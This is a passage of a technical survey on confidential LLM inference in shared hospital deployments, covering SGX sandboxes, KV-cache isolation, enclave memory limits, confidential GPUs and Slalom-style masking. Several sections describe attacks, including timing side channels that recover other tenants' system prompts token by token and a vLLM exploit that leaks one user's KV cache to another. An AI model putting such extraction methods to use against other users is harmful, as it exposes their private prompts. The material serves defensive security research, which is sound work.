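With four clients and a 112-megabyte product catalogue, a sandbox that gives each client a separate enclave caused almost 20 times as many page swaps as Chancel, and its overhead was more than 17 times as high. Across realistic workloads, Chancel's improvement over this sandbox ranged from a negligible 0.02 times to 21.18 times. Chancel's checks slowed a standard benchmark by 12.43% on average compared with unprotected code.

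The largest gains reflect the small enclave memory available at the time, 128 to 256 megabytes according to Ahmad and colleagues. Newer servers allow up to 512 gigabytes per processor, according to Hu and colleagues, so a duplicated catalogue would cause no swapping. Chancel's speed advantage may therefore not hold on these servers, but storing one copy of the weights instead of many would still save a great deal of memory.

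Occlum, which S3ML uses to run its model servers, also separates programs within one enclave. According to Ahmad and colleagues, who built a competing system, Occlum protects against accidental bugs such as buffer overflows but not against a program that deliberately leaks data. It does not let programs share memory directly or enforce permissions on the files they share. In 2021 it also depended on MPX, an Intel memory-checking feature that Linux and the GCC compiler had dropped. A hospital that distrusts the model's code would need a sandbox like Ryoan or Chancel.

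### Hiding the KV cache from the shared model

Ryoan and Chancel let the model read the prompt and try to stop it from passing the prompt on. Petridish, built by Li and colleagues, keeps the prompt away from the shared model server. It uses a virtual machine protected by AMD SEV-SNP, with an Nvidia H100 GPU in confidential mode, instead of SGX. One process generates answers for all users, and each user has a private process that performs prefill and keeps the prompt's KV cache. The operating system in the virtual machine separates the processes, so users and the model owner all have to trust it.

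To generate a token, the shared process needs attention over both the prompt and the answer so far. In each layer, it sends the new token's query to the private process, which computes the prompt's part:

G_in = sum of exp(query · key) over the prompt's tokens

A_in = sum of exp(query · key) × value over the prompt's tokens, divided by G_in

The shared process computes G_out and A_out in the same way from the answer's tokens, then combines the two parts:

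attention = (G_in × A_in + G_out × A_out) / (G_in + G_out)

If G_in is 3 and G_out is 1, the prompt's part counts for three quarters of the result. The split is mathematically exact, so it does not change the model's answers. The private processes need the weights only during prefill and can all read the same copy. They have no network access of their own, so they cannot send the weights out.

Li and colleagues tested up to 32 users and Llama models with 1 to 34 billion parameters. They report that Petridish's latency was five times better than running a complete model instance for each user, but it was still considerably slower than an unprotected shared server. With the GPU's confidential mode off, latency fell to about a third. The processes exchange data through main memory, and in confidential mode the system has to encrypt and decrypt all data passing between the GPU and the main processor.

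Petridish exposes the answer to the shared process. A hospital using it to write discharge letters would gain little, because each letter repeats the patient's name, diagnosis and medication. Li and colleagues acknowledge that users who need private answers still need their own model instances.

The evidence that Petridish hides the prompt is also incomplete. Li and colleagues argue that A_in discards most information about the prompt, and they cite a study in which attacks that reconstruct prompts from answers did poorly on real prompts. They did not test what an attacker could learn from the A_in values, which the shared process receives for every layer and new token. They also assume that the model provider follows the protocol and does not choose queries designed to extract the prompt.

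An SGX version could put each private process in an enclave. But SGX enclaves cannot share protected memory, so each enclave would need its own copy of the weights for prefill. *Stockade* (2021) proposes an SGX extension that lets a pair of enclaves share protected memory, and evaluates it on an emulated platform. Users cannot rely on the extension with existing processors.

### Tracking whose data is in GPU memory

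In August 2026, Shi and colleagues presented GIFT, which tracks each user's data through GPU memory. They first demonstrated on vLLM, a popular inference server, that one user's data can leak to another. They exploited a known flaw to take control of the server and made it use the first request's KV cache for every request. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves, both received a reply that greeted Alice. A check that allowed only approved GPU code would not have caught the attack, because the GPU ran its normal operations on the wrong data.

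GIFT keeps readable text away from the server software. The user's device tokenizes the prompt and encrypts every token with that user's key. The server can still schedule and batch requests because neither task depends on what the tokens mean. A trusted monitor decrypts the tokens just before the GPU needs them and records who owns each segment of GPU memory. Before every GPU operation, the monitor applies a rule that describes how the operation moves data. It blocks any operation that would mix two users' data, and it encrypts each result with the owner's key.

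Shi and colleagues wrote rules for 29 families of GPU operations, partly by hand. They checked the underlying descriptions with symbolic execution, which analyses a program's possible paths without running it on particular inputs. Users have to trust the monitor's code, about 5,600 lines, instead of the 3.6 million lines in vLLM and its dependencies. They must also trust Nvidia's software and, in the version for confidential virtual machines, a reduced Linux kernel of about a million lines.

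GIFT reduced maximum throughput by up to 4.1% on ordinary A800 GPUs. The confidential version, on an H100, lost up to 6.7% compared with an unprotected server. The loss rose to 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a faster method, usually a small model, proposes tokens for the main model to check. Neither version defends against side channels. An SGX version could similarly leave scheduling outside the enclave, but it would have to run the model on the CPU to keep all unencrypted data inside.

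None of these systems combines SGX, several language models and many tenants. SeSeMI comes closest, with many users and several models on SGX, but Hu and colleagues tested it on image classifiers. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) similarly find no broadly established framework that joins the available protections from end to end.

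### What shared caches reveal to other tenants

A tenant can learn about another tenant's prompts by timing the service's replies. The KV cache entries for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same beginning have the same entries for that part. Many servers keep these entries and reuse them for later requests, including those of other users. Reusing them makes the reply start sooner, so an attacker can test a guess at the beginning of somebody's prompt by sending it and measuring the delay.

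In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether response times reveal which tokens are cached, using an ordinary server with two Nvidia A100 GPUs and no enclave. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they estimated that computing a token's cache entries takes 450 microseconds, whereas loading them takes 0.22 microseconds. A single measurement detected 88% of cached tokens but wrongly flagged 10% of uncached ones. Ten measurements per token raised detection to 99% and cut false alarms to 0.3%.

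Because the server reuses any matching beginning of a prompt, the attacker can recover a prompt one token at a time instead of guessing all of it at once. Song and colleagues trained a small model on similar prompts to guess each next token, then used timing to check each guess. They recovered tokens with 89% accuracy, using an average of 5.57 guesses and 111 queries per token.

These figures cover only the recovered tokens, not whole prompts. The attack targeted 200 system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer places before each user's message. The 100 most successful attempts recovered an average of only 11.58 tokens and a maximum of 81. The quality of the guesses limited the attack, not the timing. A patient's details may be harder to guess than the stock phrases of a system prompt, unless the attacker already has a short list of likely names and diagnoses.

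Such a list is especially useful against a semantic cache, which stores complete answers and returns one when a new question has a similar meaning. Song and colleagues tried to detect whether a user had asked about a particular person with a particular medical condition. One probe detected 81.4% of these requests, and five probes detected 95.4%. With five probes, the false-alarm rate averaged 5.6%, but many of the requests behind that average were unrelated and easy to rule out. The rate was 15.2% when the user had asked about the same person with a different condition. The attack was therefore better at revealing that someone had asked about a patient than at identifying the condition they had asked about.

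The timing attack also worked over a commercial service. Song and colleagues built a document-summary application on DeepSeek's model, with all users sharing the application's account, as is common. By timing replies, they could tell with 89% accuracy and 5% false alarms whether a user had submitted any of 200 known documents. In August 2024, they also found signs of KV caching at seven of eleven model services, where repeated identical prompts got faster replies. Faster replies show that a service caches prompts, but do not by themselves show that separate customers share the cache.

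The same attack should work against an SGX service with a shared cache. The attacker is a legitimate user who times their own replies, so neither memory encryption nor attestation helps. With several models, each model's cache could leak, although an attacker who sees only the final reply would have to work out how much each model contributed to the total delay.

The layouts also differ in whether users share a KV cache. Fresh enclaves and those dedicated to one user have no cache to share with other users. A per-model enclave shares its cache unless the server separates entries by tenant. Chancel would prevent users from filling a shared cache as they go, because threads cannot write to common memory while requests are running. GIFT's rule against mixing data should prevent one user's request from reading another's cache.

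Song and colleagues propose reusing cached entries only in groups of several tokens, so that an attacker must guess a whole group correctly. With groups of four, their attack still recovered 49.0% of tokens, down from 91.5%, and needed an average of 471 queries per token, up from 215.

A separate cache for each tenant prevents tenants from learning about one another's requests through the cache, while still letting the hospital's staff reuse entries from their colleagues' requests. However, the server must compute and store common text separately for each tenant. It could still share entries for public instructions loaded at start-up, since their presence in the cache doesn't depend on what users have asked.

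## How much of a model fits in enclave memory

Models running in enclaves need enclave memory for both their weights and their KV caches. The first SGX processors set aside 128 megabytes for everything related to enclaves, while even a small language model needs about 100 times as much. Current servers allow up to 512 gigabytes of enclave memory per processor, but Intel had to remove part of the original protection to reach that size.

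### The original memory and its counters

*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the hardware that protected enclave memory in the first SGX processors. This engine divides memory into 64-byte lines and keeps a counter for each line, called its version, which changes with every write. When a line leaves the processor, the engine encrypts it with a secret key, the line's address and its version, so the same data looks different each time the processor writes it. The engine also stores an authentication code computed from the encrypted line, its address and its version, and this code no longer matches if somebody alters the line in memory.

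An attacker with access to the memory chips could still copy a line with its authentication code and version, then put all three back later. Protection against this kind of replay is called freshness. Gueron explains that without it, an attacker could replace a genuine enclave's program code with a recorded copy of a forged enclave's code, and the processor would still report the genuine enclave's identity.

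The engine prevents replay with a tree of counters. It groups the versions in eights and authenticates each group with a counter one level up, then groups and authenticates those counters the same way, and so on up the tree. The top level takes up 4 kilobytes and stays inside the processor, where an attacker cannot change it. A write advances the line's version and the counters above it, so old values copied back into memory no longer match the top level. When the engine finds a mismatch, it discards the data and locks the memory controller. The machine then hangs until somebody reboots it, and the engine restarts with new keys.

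This protection takes up memory and time. Of the 128 megabytes, 96 are available for data, and most of the rest holds versions and authentication codes. *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (Kumar, Panda and Sarangi, 2022) reports an EPC of 92 megabytes on its test machine. A read can require six lines from memory instead of one if the engine's small cache holds none of the necessary counters. Gueron measured a slowdown of 2.2% to 14%, with an average of 5.5%, using a program that plays the board game Go and fits entirely in enclave memory.

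### When an enclave outgrows its memory

An enclave can be larger than the EPC, because the host can move some of its pages to ordinary memory and bring them back later. The host is untrusted, so the processor protects each page during the move:

1. The host marks a page as blocked, and the processor stops creating new address translations for it.
2. The host interrupts every core that is running the enclave, which makes those cores discard their stored translations. The processor checks that this has happened before it lets the page go.
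3. The processor encrypts the page and computes an authentication code that covers its contents, its owner, its address and a number used only once. It writes the encrypted page and the code to ordinary memory and keeps the number in the EPC.
4. When the enclave next needs the page, a page fault stops the thread and hands control to the host. The host finds a free place in the EPC, often by evicting another page.
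5. The processor decrypts the returning page and checks it against the code and the stored number. It rejects a page that the host has altered or replaced with an older copy. If the page passes, the host can resume the thread.

Kumar and colleagues found that evicting a page takes 12,000 processor cycles on average, not counting loading it back. In one of their tests, evictions rose 100-fold once a program outgrew the EPC, and the cycles spent looking up address translations rose more than 124-fold.

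### One token through the old memory

Meta's Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, has about 6.7 billion weights, which take about 13.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The model reads nearly all of them for every token it decodes, and it uses its layers in the same order each time. By the time it needs the first layer again, the host has probably evicted it to make room for the later ones. The paging work for one token is then:

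13.5 billion bytes ÷ 4,096 bytes per page ≈ 3.3 million pages

3.3 million pages × 12,000 cycles per page ≈ 40 billion cycles

A core running at 3.6 gigahertz needs about 11 seconds for that many cycles. At this rate, a 400-token discharge letter would take over 70 minutes. Keeping part of the model in enclave memory would save little time, since 92 megabytes is only 0.7% of the weights. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each would cut the time to just under 3 seconds per token. Batching would let each pass through the weights produce a token for several users, but each user would still wait 11 seconds for the next token.

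These figures are calculated, not measured. Splitting the evictions across several cores could shorten the wait, but the 12,000 cycles don't include reloading and checking the pages or the model's arithmetic. The estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 50 for the model to generate even five tokens per second with the old EPC.

The KV cache needs space too. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each layer stores keys and values that are 4,096 numbers wide:

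2 × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes per token

The key-value cache of Llama 2 7B takes half a mebibyte per token, four times as much as that of Llama 3 8B, because Llama 3 8B has a quarter as many key-value heads. A conversation of 4,096 tokens, the longest that Llama 2 supports, fills 2 gibibytes. Even without any weights, the old EPC could hold the cache for fewer than 200 tokens. The model reads the whole cache to generate each new token, so a full-length conversation would add about 1.7 seconds of evictions per token to the 11 seconds for the weights.

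### How systems coped with 128 megabytes

Smaller models could run in the old memory if developers managed that memory themselves instead of leaving it to the host. *InferONNX* (Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis, 2025) did this for image models with files of up to 451 megabytes. It used a 46-megabyte inference engine because PyTorch and TensorFlow were too large, at about 760 megabytes and 1.3 gigabytes. With its libraries and settings, the software took 59 of the roughly 100 megabytes available, which left 41 for the model.

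They then divided each model into parts that run one after another, and stored the parts encrypted on disk. For each request, the enclave loads a part, decrypts it, runs it and passes the result to the next part. Any operation that ran at least 12 times slower inside the enclave than outside got its own part.

The number of parts a model needed did not closely match its file size. DenseNet121, at 31 megabytes, needed 31 parts, while Inception V3, at 91 megabytes, needed 23. Memory also has to hold each operation's intermediate results, whose size depends on the model's structure. The largest model, EfficientNet V2, needed 77 parts.

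To measure how much the small EPC slows inference, Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis first ran the models whole. With the model already in memory, EfficientNet V2 ran 3.65 times slower inside the enclave than outside, and the other large models ran 2.15 to 2.38 times slower. Instructions per cycle were about the same for every model, so they attribute the slowdown mainly to page swapping. Loading a large model from disk for each request made it another 3.84 to 6.2 times slower.

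Dividing the models recovered much of that loss. The large models ran 2.64 to 4.04 times faster and two medium-sized ones almost 1.5 times faster, but the two smallest changed little. These speedups are relative to loading the whole model from disk for every request, so they do not show that a divided model is faster than one that stays in memory.

In *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments*, Narra, Lin and colleagues (2019) ran the image model VGG-16 in an enclave with a 128-megabyte memory limit. It ran 18.3 times slower than on an unprotected processor when they loaded all the weights in advance, but only 6.4 times slower when they loaded weights as the model needed them. Loading in advance was probably slower because the host had to evict many of the weights before the model could use them.

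Neither approach would have made a language model practical to run. An image model uses its weights once per picture, whereas Llama 2 7B would have to load 13.5 gigabytes from disk for every token, in more than 300 parts. Some of its weight matrices are 90 megabytes each, over twice the space InferONNX has left for a model, and InferONNX cannot divide a single operation. The KV cache would also have to persist between parts. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis acknowledge that such persistent data can outgrow the EPC and cause page swapping again. InferONNX also serves only one client at a time, partly to reduce side channels.

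### How servers got larger enclaves

Scalable SGX removed the need for these workarounds on servers. Intel gives the following limits, where a socket is the place for one processor on the main circuit board:

| Processor generation | Largest EPC |
|---|---|
| Before third-generation Xeon Scalable | 256 MB |
| Third-generation Xeon Scalable | 512 GB per socket, 1 TB with two sockets |
| Fourth-generation Xeon Scalable | 512 or 128 GB, depending on the processor |
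| Fifth-generation Xeon Scalable | 512, 128 or 64 GB, depending on the processor |
| Xeon 6 | 512 GB per socket, 1 TB with two sockets |
| Xeon 6+ | Around 1 TB, depending on the processor and platform |

The server's firmware settings can lower these limits, and two servers of the same generation can differ eightfold, so the hospital's provider has to check the exact processor and its configuration.

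Extending the counter tree to this size would require much more on-chip storage or more memory accesses per read. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to cover more memory. The first stores more top-level counters in the processor, and coverage grows only in proportion to their number. Going from 96 megabytes to 512 gigabytes would take about 21 megabytes of on-chip storage instead of 4 kilobytes. The second adds levels to the tree, each of which multiplies coverage by eight. The same increase would take five more levels, and a read could need another memory access for each one. Either way, at the original proportions, the versions, codes and counters for 512 gigabytes of data would fill about another 137 gigabytes.

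Johnson and colleagues dropped the tree. Scalable SGX encrypts memory with AES-XTS, a standard method that uses a key and the data's address but no counter. The processor therefore doesn't need to store or fetch a version for each line, so encryption adds only a small delay to each memory access.

Once the weights fit in enclave memory, paging is no longer the main source of overhead. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 on fifth-generation Xeon servers with the EPC set as large as possible. SGX reduced speed by only about 5–6% in their single-socket tests.

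### What the larger memory gave up

The counter tree had also stopped some software attacks, so Johnson and colleagues had to replace that protection. Servers have complicated memory layouts, and a malicious host might make two addresses lead to the same physical location, then use an ordinary address to overwrite enclave memory. The old engine would have detected the change when the enclave next read the data, but encryption without the tree would not.

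Scalable SGX instead uses one bit per memory line, stored in the spare space of error-correcting memory, to record whether the line was written as enclave memory. If ordinary software reads an enclave line, it receives a fixed value rather than the encrypted data. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. This bit cannot be used to detect two EPC addresses that map to the same memory location, so trusted firmware checks for those when the server starts.

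Johnson and colleagues conclude that, with these measures, software still cannot read, alter or replay enclave memory. An attacker with equipment attached to the memory hardware can alter or replay it, because nothing detects the change. Intel's support page describes the larger EPC as "integrity-protected", but this is true only against software attacks. *SecScale*, a 2024 proposal for a different server TEE, likewise concludes that enlarging the memory weakened security by making replay attacks possible.

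Encryption without counters also hides less because, as a technical paper from Intel (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under a given key. The method encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so an attacker who watches the memory long enough can build a dictionary for each 16-byte block. Intel therefore claims confidentiality only against a physical attacker who sees each ciphertext once, such as a thief who reads the chips after a shutdown.

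A model's weights reveal little in this way because they stay unchanged after loading. The KV cache and working memory are more exposed because the server rewrites them for each request. If two prompts begin with the same text and the server stores their cache entries at the same addresses, the ciphertexts should match, and an observer could tell that the prompts share a beginning. This is an inference from how the encryption works, not a demonstrated attack on language models. Intel suggests mixing fresh random values into sensitive data at every write, which takes extra storage.

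Some processors offer an optional mode that adds a short authentication code to each cache line. The code detects some kinds of tampering, but it does not depend on a counter, so an old line restored with its old code still passes the check. Intel's table lists no protection against physical replay with or without this mode. Intel says such attacks were always outside the encryption's scope, but researchers have since carried them out.

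In a server with two sockets, enclave data also travels between the processors. Johnson and colleagues kept counter-based encryption for that link, with protection against tampering and replay, so an attacker who taps the link faces a stronger defence than one who taps the memory.

### Fitting several models and many users

Suppose the hospital's service uses three models the size of Llama 2 7B: the clinical model, the medication model and the judge. Their weights take 40.5 gigabytes. If each user has a full 4,096-token conversation with all three, the KV caches take another 6.4 gigabytes per user. The total depends mostly on whether users share the weights:

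| Simultaneous users | One shared copy of the weights | A copy for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 GB | 47 GB |
| 10 | 105 GB | 469 GB |
| 20 | 169 GB | 939 GB |
| 70 | 491 GB | 3,286 GB |

These totals leave out the router, the program code and working memory. An EPC of 512 gigabytes could hold about 70 users with shared weights but only about ten with separate copies. On a processor limited to 64 gigabytes, even with shared weights, memory would run out after three or four users and the host would have to evict pages. The limit applies to the whole machine, so other tenants' enclaves also use the space.

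The separate copies are necessary because ordinary enclaves cannot share private pages. The processor records only one owner for each page in the EPC, and one address at which that owner may use it. If the host tries to give the page to a second enclave, the instruction fails. Encryption does not cause this limit, since all enclaves on a machine use the same memory key. Users can share weights only by sharing the enclave that holds them, which requires the software walls or per-model servers described earlier.

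Enclaves can share ordinary memory, but the host can read and change it. Reading does no harm if the model's weights are public, but the host could still alter them. Each enclave would therefore have to copy each piece of the weights into its own memory and check it there before using it. This would save enclave memory, but each enclave would have to repeat much of the work of paging for every token.

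Very large models exceed even the current limits. A model with a trillion parameters takes 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, twice the EPC of a two-socket server. At 8 bits, the weights alone would fill the EPC. At 4 bits, the weights would take half a terabyte and leave room for KV caches, but not for a second model of the same size.

### Adding memory to a running enclave

The original SGX instructions required the host to add every page before the enclave started, so developers had to decide in advance how much memory an enclave would need. This is awkward for a KV cache, which grows with the conversation.

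SGX2, a later set of instructions, lets the host add pages to a running enclave. The enclave has to accept each new page explicitly, so the host cannot add one undetected. Scalable SGX, not SGX2, enlarged the EPC and changed how the processor encrypts it, though Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis call both developments SGX v2.0.

Adding pages this way is slow because control passes back and forth between the enclave and the operating system. *Adaptive and Efficient Dynamic Memory Management for Hardware Enclaves* (2025) counts at least three such switches to add a page, at least five if the enclave waits until it needs the page, and at least nine to remove one. On the paper's test machine, adding an enclave page took about 30 microseconds, compared with about 8 for a new page in an ordinary program.

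Each token adds 128 pages to Llama 2 7B's KV cache. At 30 microseconds per page, adding them takes about 4 milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice while the model writes its answer. During prefill, however, the server needs space for the whole prompt at once. Adding pages one by one for a 4,000-token prompt would delay the first word of the answer by about 15 seconds.

A server can avoid this delay by adding the memory when it starts, then clearing and reusing it as conversations end. Other enclaves cannot use the reserved pages unless the host evicts them. For the three-model service, reserving memory for 20 full-length conversations would occupy 129 gigabytes even when nobody was connected.

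## Running the model inside the enclave or partly on a GPU

A server with enough enclave memory can run a whole language model inside SGX. On a single CPU, SGX slows the model only slightly, but a CPU generates text many times more slowly than a GPU. A service that needs a GPU can use one with its own TEE, or it can keep the readable data in the enclave and send disguised numbers to an ordinary GPU to be multiplied.

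### Ordinary software in an enclave

An inference server is usually a Python program built on large numerical libraries. It relies on an operating system to open files, create threads and manage connections, and an enclave provides none of these services. With Intel's original development kit, programmers had to split such a program by hand into a part inside the enclave and a part outside.

Gramine, an open-source library operating system, makes this unnecessary. It runs inside the enclave with the program and intercepts the program's system calls, handling some itself and passing the rest to the host. It also encrypts stored files and checks them for tampering. Chrapek and colleagues used Gramine for their SGX tests and found that a system call it only partly implements can slow a complex program considerably.

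The developer describes the enclave in a manifest file, which specifies which program runs, how much memory the enclave has, how many threads it can use, which files the program may trust, and where to obtain decryption keys. Gramine includes the manifest, with a hash of each trusted file, in the enclave's measurement. The host therefore cannot replace a library or a listed settings file without changing the measurement that the hospital checks.

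Software in an enclave loses time to memory encryption, to paging if it outgrows the EPC, and to exits to the host, which also invalidate cached data. Generating text should need few exits, because it consists mostly of arithmetic on weights already in memory.

### SGX and TDX on one processor

Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two servers with fifth-generation Xeon processors. One server had two 32-core chips, the other had two 60-core chips, and each had 512 gigabytes of memory. They first compared several inference libraries on the 7-billion-parameter model. Intel's extension for PyTorch was the fastest, while vLLM was 50% slower and Hugging Face's library 100% slower, so the choice of library affected speed far more than the choice of TEE.

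The main comparison used 1,024-token prompts and 128-token answers, with throughput measured on six requests at a time and latency on one. SGX reduced performance by 4.80–6.15% compared with the same machine without protection, and TDX reduced it by 5.51–10.68%. An ordinary virtual machine was 1.82–5.38% slower than the bare machine, which accounts for much of the difference between SGX and TDX. SGX avoids this overhead because an enclave runs directly on the host's operating system.

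All these setups produced tokens faster than one every 200 milliseconds, which Chrapek and colleagues treat as human reading speed. At that limit, a 400-token discharge letter takes 80 seconds, and a 6% overhead accounts for less than five seconds of that. Under SGX and TDX, some tokens took much longer than the rest. Chrapek and colleagues left these outliers, about 0.64% of the samples, out of their latency plots, so users might notice occasional pauses that don't appear there.

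The result was not peculiar to Llama 2. Five other models with 6 to 8 billion parameters had overheads of 3.1–13.1%.

Many of the Xeon's best results depended on Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), the processor's matrix-multiplication unit. Chrapek and colleagues studied it under TDX, which is easier to configure than SGX but was slower. With 16-bit weights, AMX made small batches only 1–4% faster but large ones several times faster. The processor spends most of its time on a small batch fetching weights, but it reuses each weight for many requests in a large batch, which leaves more arithmetic for AMX to speed up. With 8-bit weights, running without AMX increased latency by up to 1,700% because Intel's library had no efficient alternative.

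Larger batches also reduced the relative overhead of TDX. With 8-bit weights, it fell from 9–11% to 6% or less at a batch size of 64. With 16-bit weights, it fell from 7–10% to 4–7% at a batch size of around 512. Longer prompts also reduced the overhead up to 2,048 tokens, after which it rose again because the growing KV cache no longer fitted well in the processor's caches. SGX probably follows the same pattern, since it also encrypts memory, but these tests did not cover it.

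### Losses across two processors

A server with two sockets offers twice the enclave memory, but a model runs much more slowly when it spans both sockets. Chrapek and colleagues measured TDX overheads of 12.11–23.81% on two sockets. The SGX overhead reached 230%, so they left those results out of their charts.

Part of the loss comes from the encrypted link between the processors, but the larger problem for SGX is data placement. Each processor reaches its own memory faster than the other's, so an operating system normally tries to store data near the core that uses it. SGX presents all enclave memory to the program as a single region, so the whole model may end up in one processor's memory, and the other processor then has to fetch everything over the link.

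A similar problem can arise within one processor. Some Xeons have a firmware option that divides a single chip's memory into several regions. This normally speeds up machine learning, but in a protected environment it raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%, so Chrapek and colleagues turned it off.

The hospital's three 7-billion-parameter models have 40.5 gigabytes of weights, which fit in the memory attached to one processor. An operator with a two-socket server could run a complete copy on each processor and avoid most traffic between them. A model too large for one socket can't avoid that traffic. When Chrapek and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter model across both sockets under TDX, it no longer met the 200-millisecond limit. The terabyte of enclave memory on a two-socket server is therefore more useful for several smaller models than for one very large one.

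### Confidential GPUs

Chrapek and colleagues also rented an Nvidia H100 GPU with 94 gigabytes of memory from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its host had an AMD processor, so this test covered neither SGX nor TDX. Confidential mode reduced the throughput of Llama 2 7B by 4.4–7.5%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer prompts. Most of the slowdown came from starting operations on the GPU and from encrypting data sent between the GPU and the main processor.

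*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses on a newer H200 GPU paired with a TDX virtual machine. For Llama 3.1 8B with 128-token prompts and answers, the throughput overhead was 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64. The overhead on the time to the first token was 38.3% for 32-token prompts and 11.2% for 1,024-token prompts.

Both teams compared confidential mode with an ordinary virtual machine and GPU, so the baseline does not explain the gap. Schambach and colleagues used 8-bit weights and Nvidia's optimised software, so the GPU probably finished each step sooner, which would make the fixed time needed to start each step a larger share of the total. The difference in host processors may also matter. Until someone tests both setups under the same conditions, an operator should not assume that confidential mode adds only 4–8% overhead.

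The H100 also does not encrypt its own memory or NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, so a confidential service has to send data between GPUs through the host. Linking several single-GPU virtual machines is slow too, because confidential ones exchange data at 3 gigabytes per second instead of 40. According to Chrapek and colleagues, Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the connection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a Blackwell system with TDX in which the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

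### What the user has to trust

The options differ more in what the user has to trust than in speed. The slowdowns below come from Chrapek and colleagues, for one processor or one GPU:

| Option | Slowdown | Software the user has to trust | Where data is unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX with Gramine | 4.80–6.15% | The inference program, its libraries and Gramine | Inside the processor |
| TDX | 5.51–10.68% | The inference program, its libraries and a full operating system | Inside the processor |
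| Confidential H100 | 4–8% | Everything in the protected virtual machine, plus Nvidia's driver and firmware | Inside the processor and GPU, including GPU memory |

A full operating system has its own administrators, who can undermine the protection. Many clouds manage their servers with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine as its most privileged user. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the commands run inside the protected area.

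EnclaveX measures the inference program separately and gives decryption keys only to that program. It also disables the guest system's functions for copying out a program's memory. These additions caused no measurable slowdown. They give the application some of the isolation that SGX provides in hardware, but the user still has to trust the guest's kernel. With TDX, the user or operator also has to set up disk encryption, which Gramine handles automatically.

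Commercial services have mostly chosen GPUs despite the extra software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists NEAR AI Cloud, RedPill, Venice, Tinfoil and Chutes among the companies that sell confidential inference, and describes Nvidia's platform as the most mature for AI.

### When the main processor was cheaper

Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of generating a million tokens with Llama 2 7B on a CPU with TDX and on a confidential H100 GPU. They based the CPU's cost on Google Cloud's spot prices, which are discounted rates for spare capacity. The GPU cost up to 100% more for small batches, but the gap shrank as batches grew and disappeared at a batch size of 128.

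Longer prompts favoured the GPU even more. At a batch size of four, doubling the prompt length turned an 86% cost advantage for the processor into a 10% disadvantage. Using more than 32 cores helped the processor little, because fetching data from memory then became the limit.

Spot prices change, and the comparison did not include SGX, but the underlying reason should hold for longer. A GPU costs a lot per hour and is worth the price only when it has enough work. A small model that answers a few short questions at a time suits a protected processor. The hospital's 4,000-token prompts would favour a GPU, particularly if many clinicians used the service at once.

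### Disguising data for an ordinary GPU

A provider whose GPUs lack a confidential mode would lose a lot of speed by leaving them idle. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary GPU ran a three-billion-parameter Llama model about 14 times faster, on average, than the CPU did under TDX.

Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying the user's data by fixed weights. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, showed how an SGX enclave can hand this work to a GPU without revealing the data. For a layer that multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W, the procedure is:

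1. Before a request arrives, the enclave generates a list of random numbers r, called a mask. It computes Wr and stores the result in encrypted form.
2. When it needs Wx, the enclave sends x + r to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns W(x + r), which equals Wx + Wr.
4. The enclave subtracts the stored Wr and obtains Wx.
5. The enclave applies the layer's remaining operations itself and uses a new mask for the next layer.

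The mask hides x completely only if the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Suppose it wraps at 11, with x = 3 and r = 9. The sum is 12, so the GPU receives 1. Every value of x from 0 to 10 could have produced that 1 with some equally likely r, so the 1 reveals nothing about x. If W is 4, the GPU returns 4 × 1 = 4. The enclave subtracts 4 × 9 = 36, which wraps to 3, and gets 1. This is correct because 4 × 3 = 12 also wraps to 1.

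Slalom computes modulo a prime close to 16.8 million, which is large enough that the real results never wrap around. It also scales the model's weights and inputs and rounds them to whole numbers, which reduced accuracy by less than 0.5% in its tests on image models. The enclave generates the masks with a cryptographic pseudorandom number generator, so the protection depends on that generator as well as on SGX.

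The method works only for linear operations, in which the mask's effect is a separate term that the enclave can subtract. Activation functions and normalisation have to stay inside the enclave. In a language model, the embedding lookup would also stay there, and its memory accesses can reveal the user's input. The attention step would stay there too, because it multiplies queries by keys, and both come from the user's text. The enclave cannot prepare a correction for those products before the text arrives, so it also has to hold the KV cache.

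The prompt and the intermediate results are hidden from the GPU, but the weights are stored there in readable form. Slalom therefore suits an operator that owns the model or uses a public one, but it does not protect a model owner from the operator. The host can also count the exchanges between the enclave and the GPU and measure their size, which reveals roughly how many tokens the enclave is processing.

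### Checking the GPU's answers

A dishonest host could make the GPU return wrong results. Slalom detects this with a method devised by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds. The enclave chooses a secret list of random numbers s and computes sW in advance. When the GPU returns a result, the enclave removes the mask to get y and checks this equation:

s · y = (sW) · x

The check never rejects a correct result and accepts a wrong one only by chance. For a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix in Llama 3 8B, the check takes 18,432 multiplications, while computing the result takes 58.7 million. Tramèr and Boneh ran the check twice per layer, which for a 50-layer model gave the host less than a one in 22 billion chance of getting a false result accepted.

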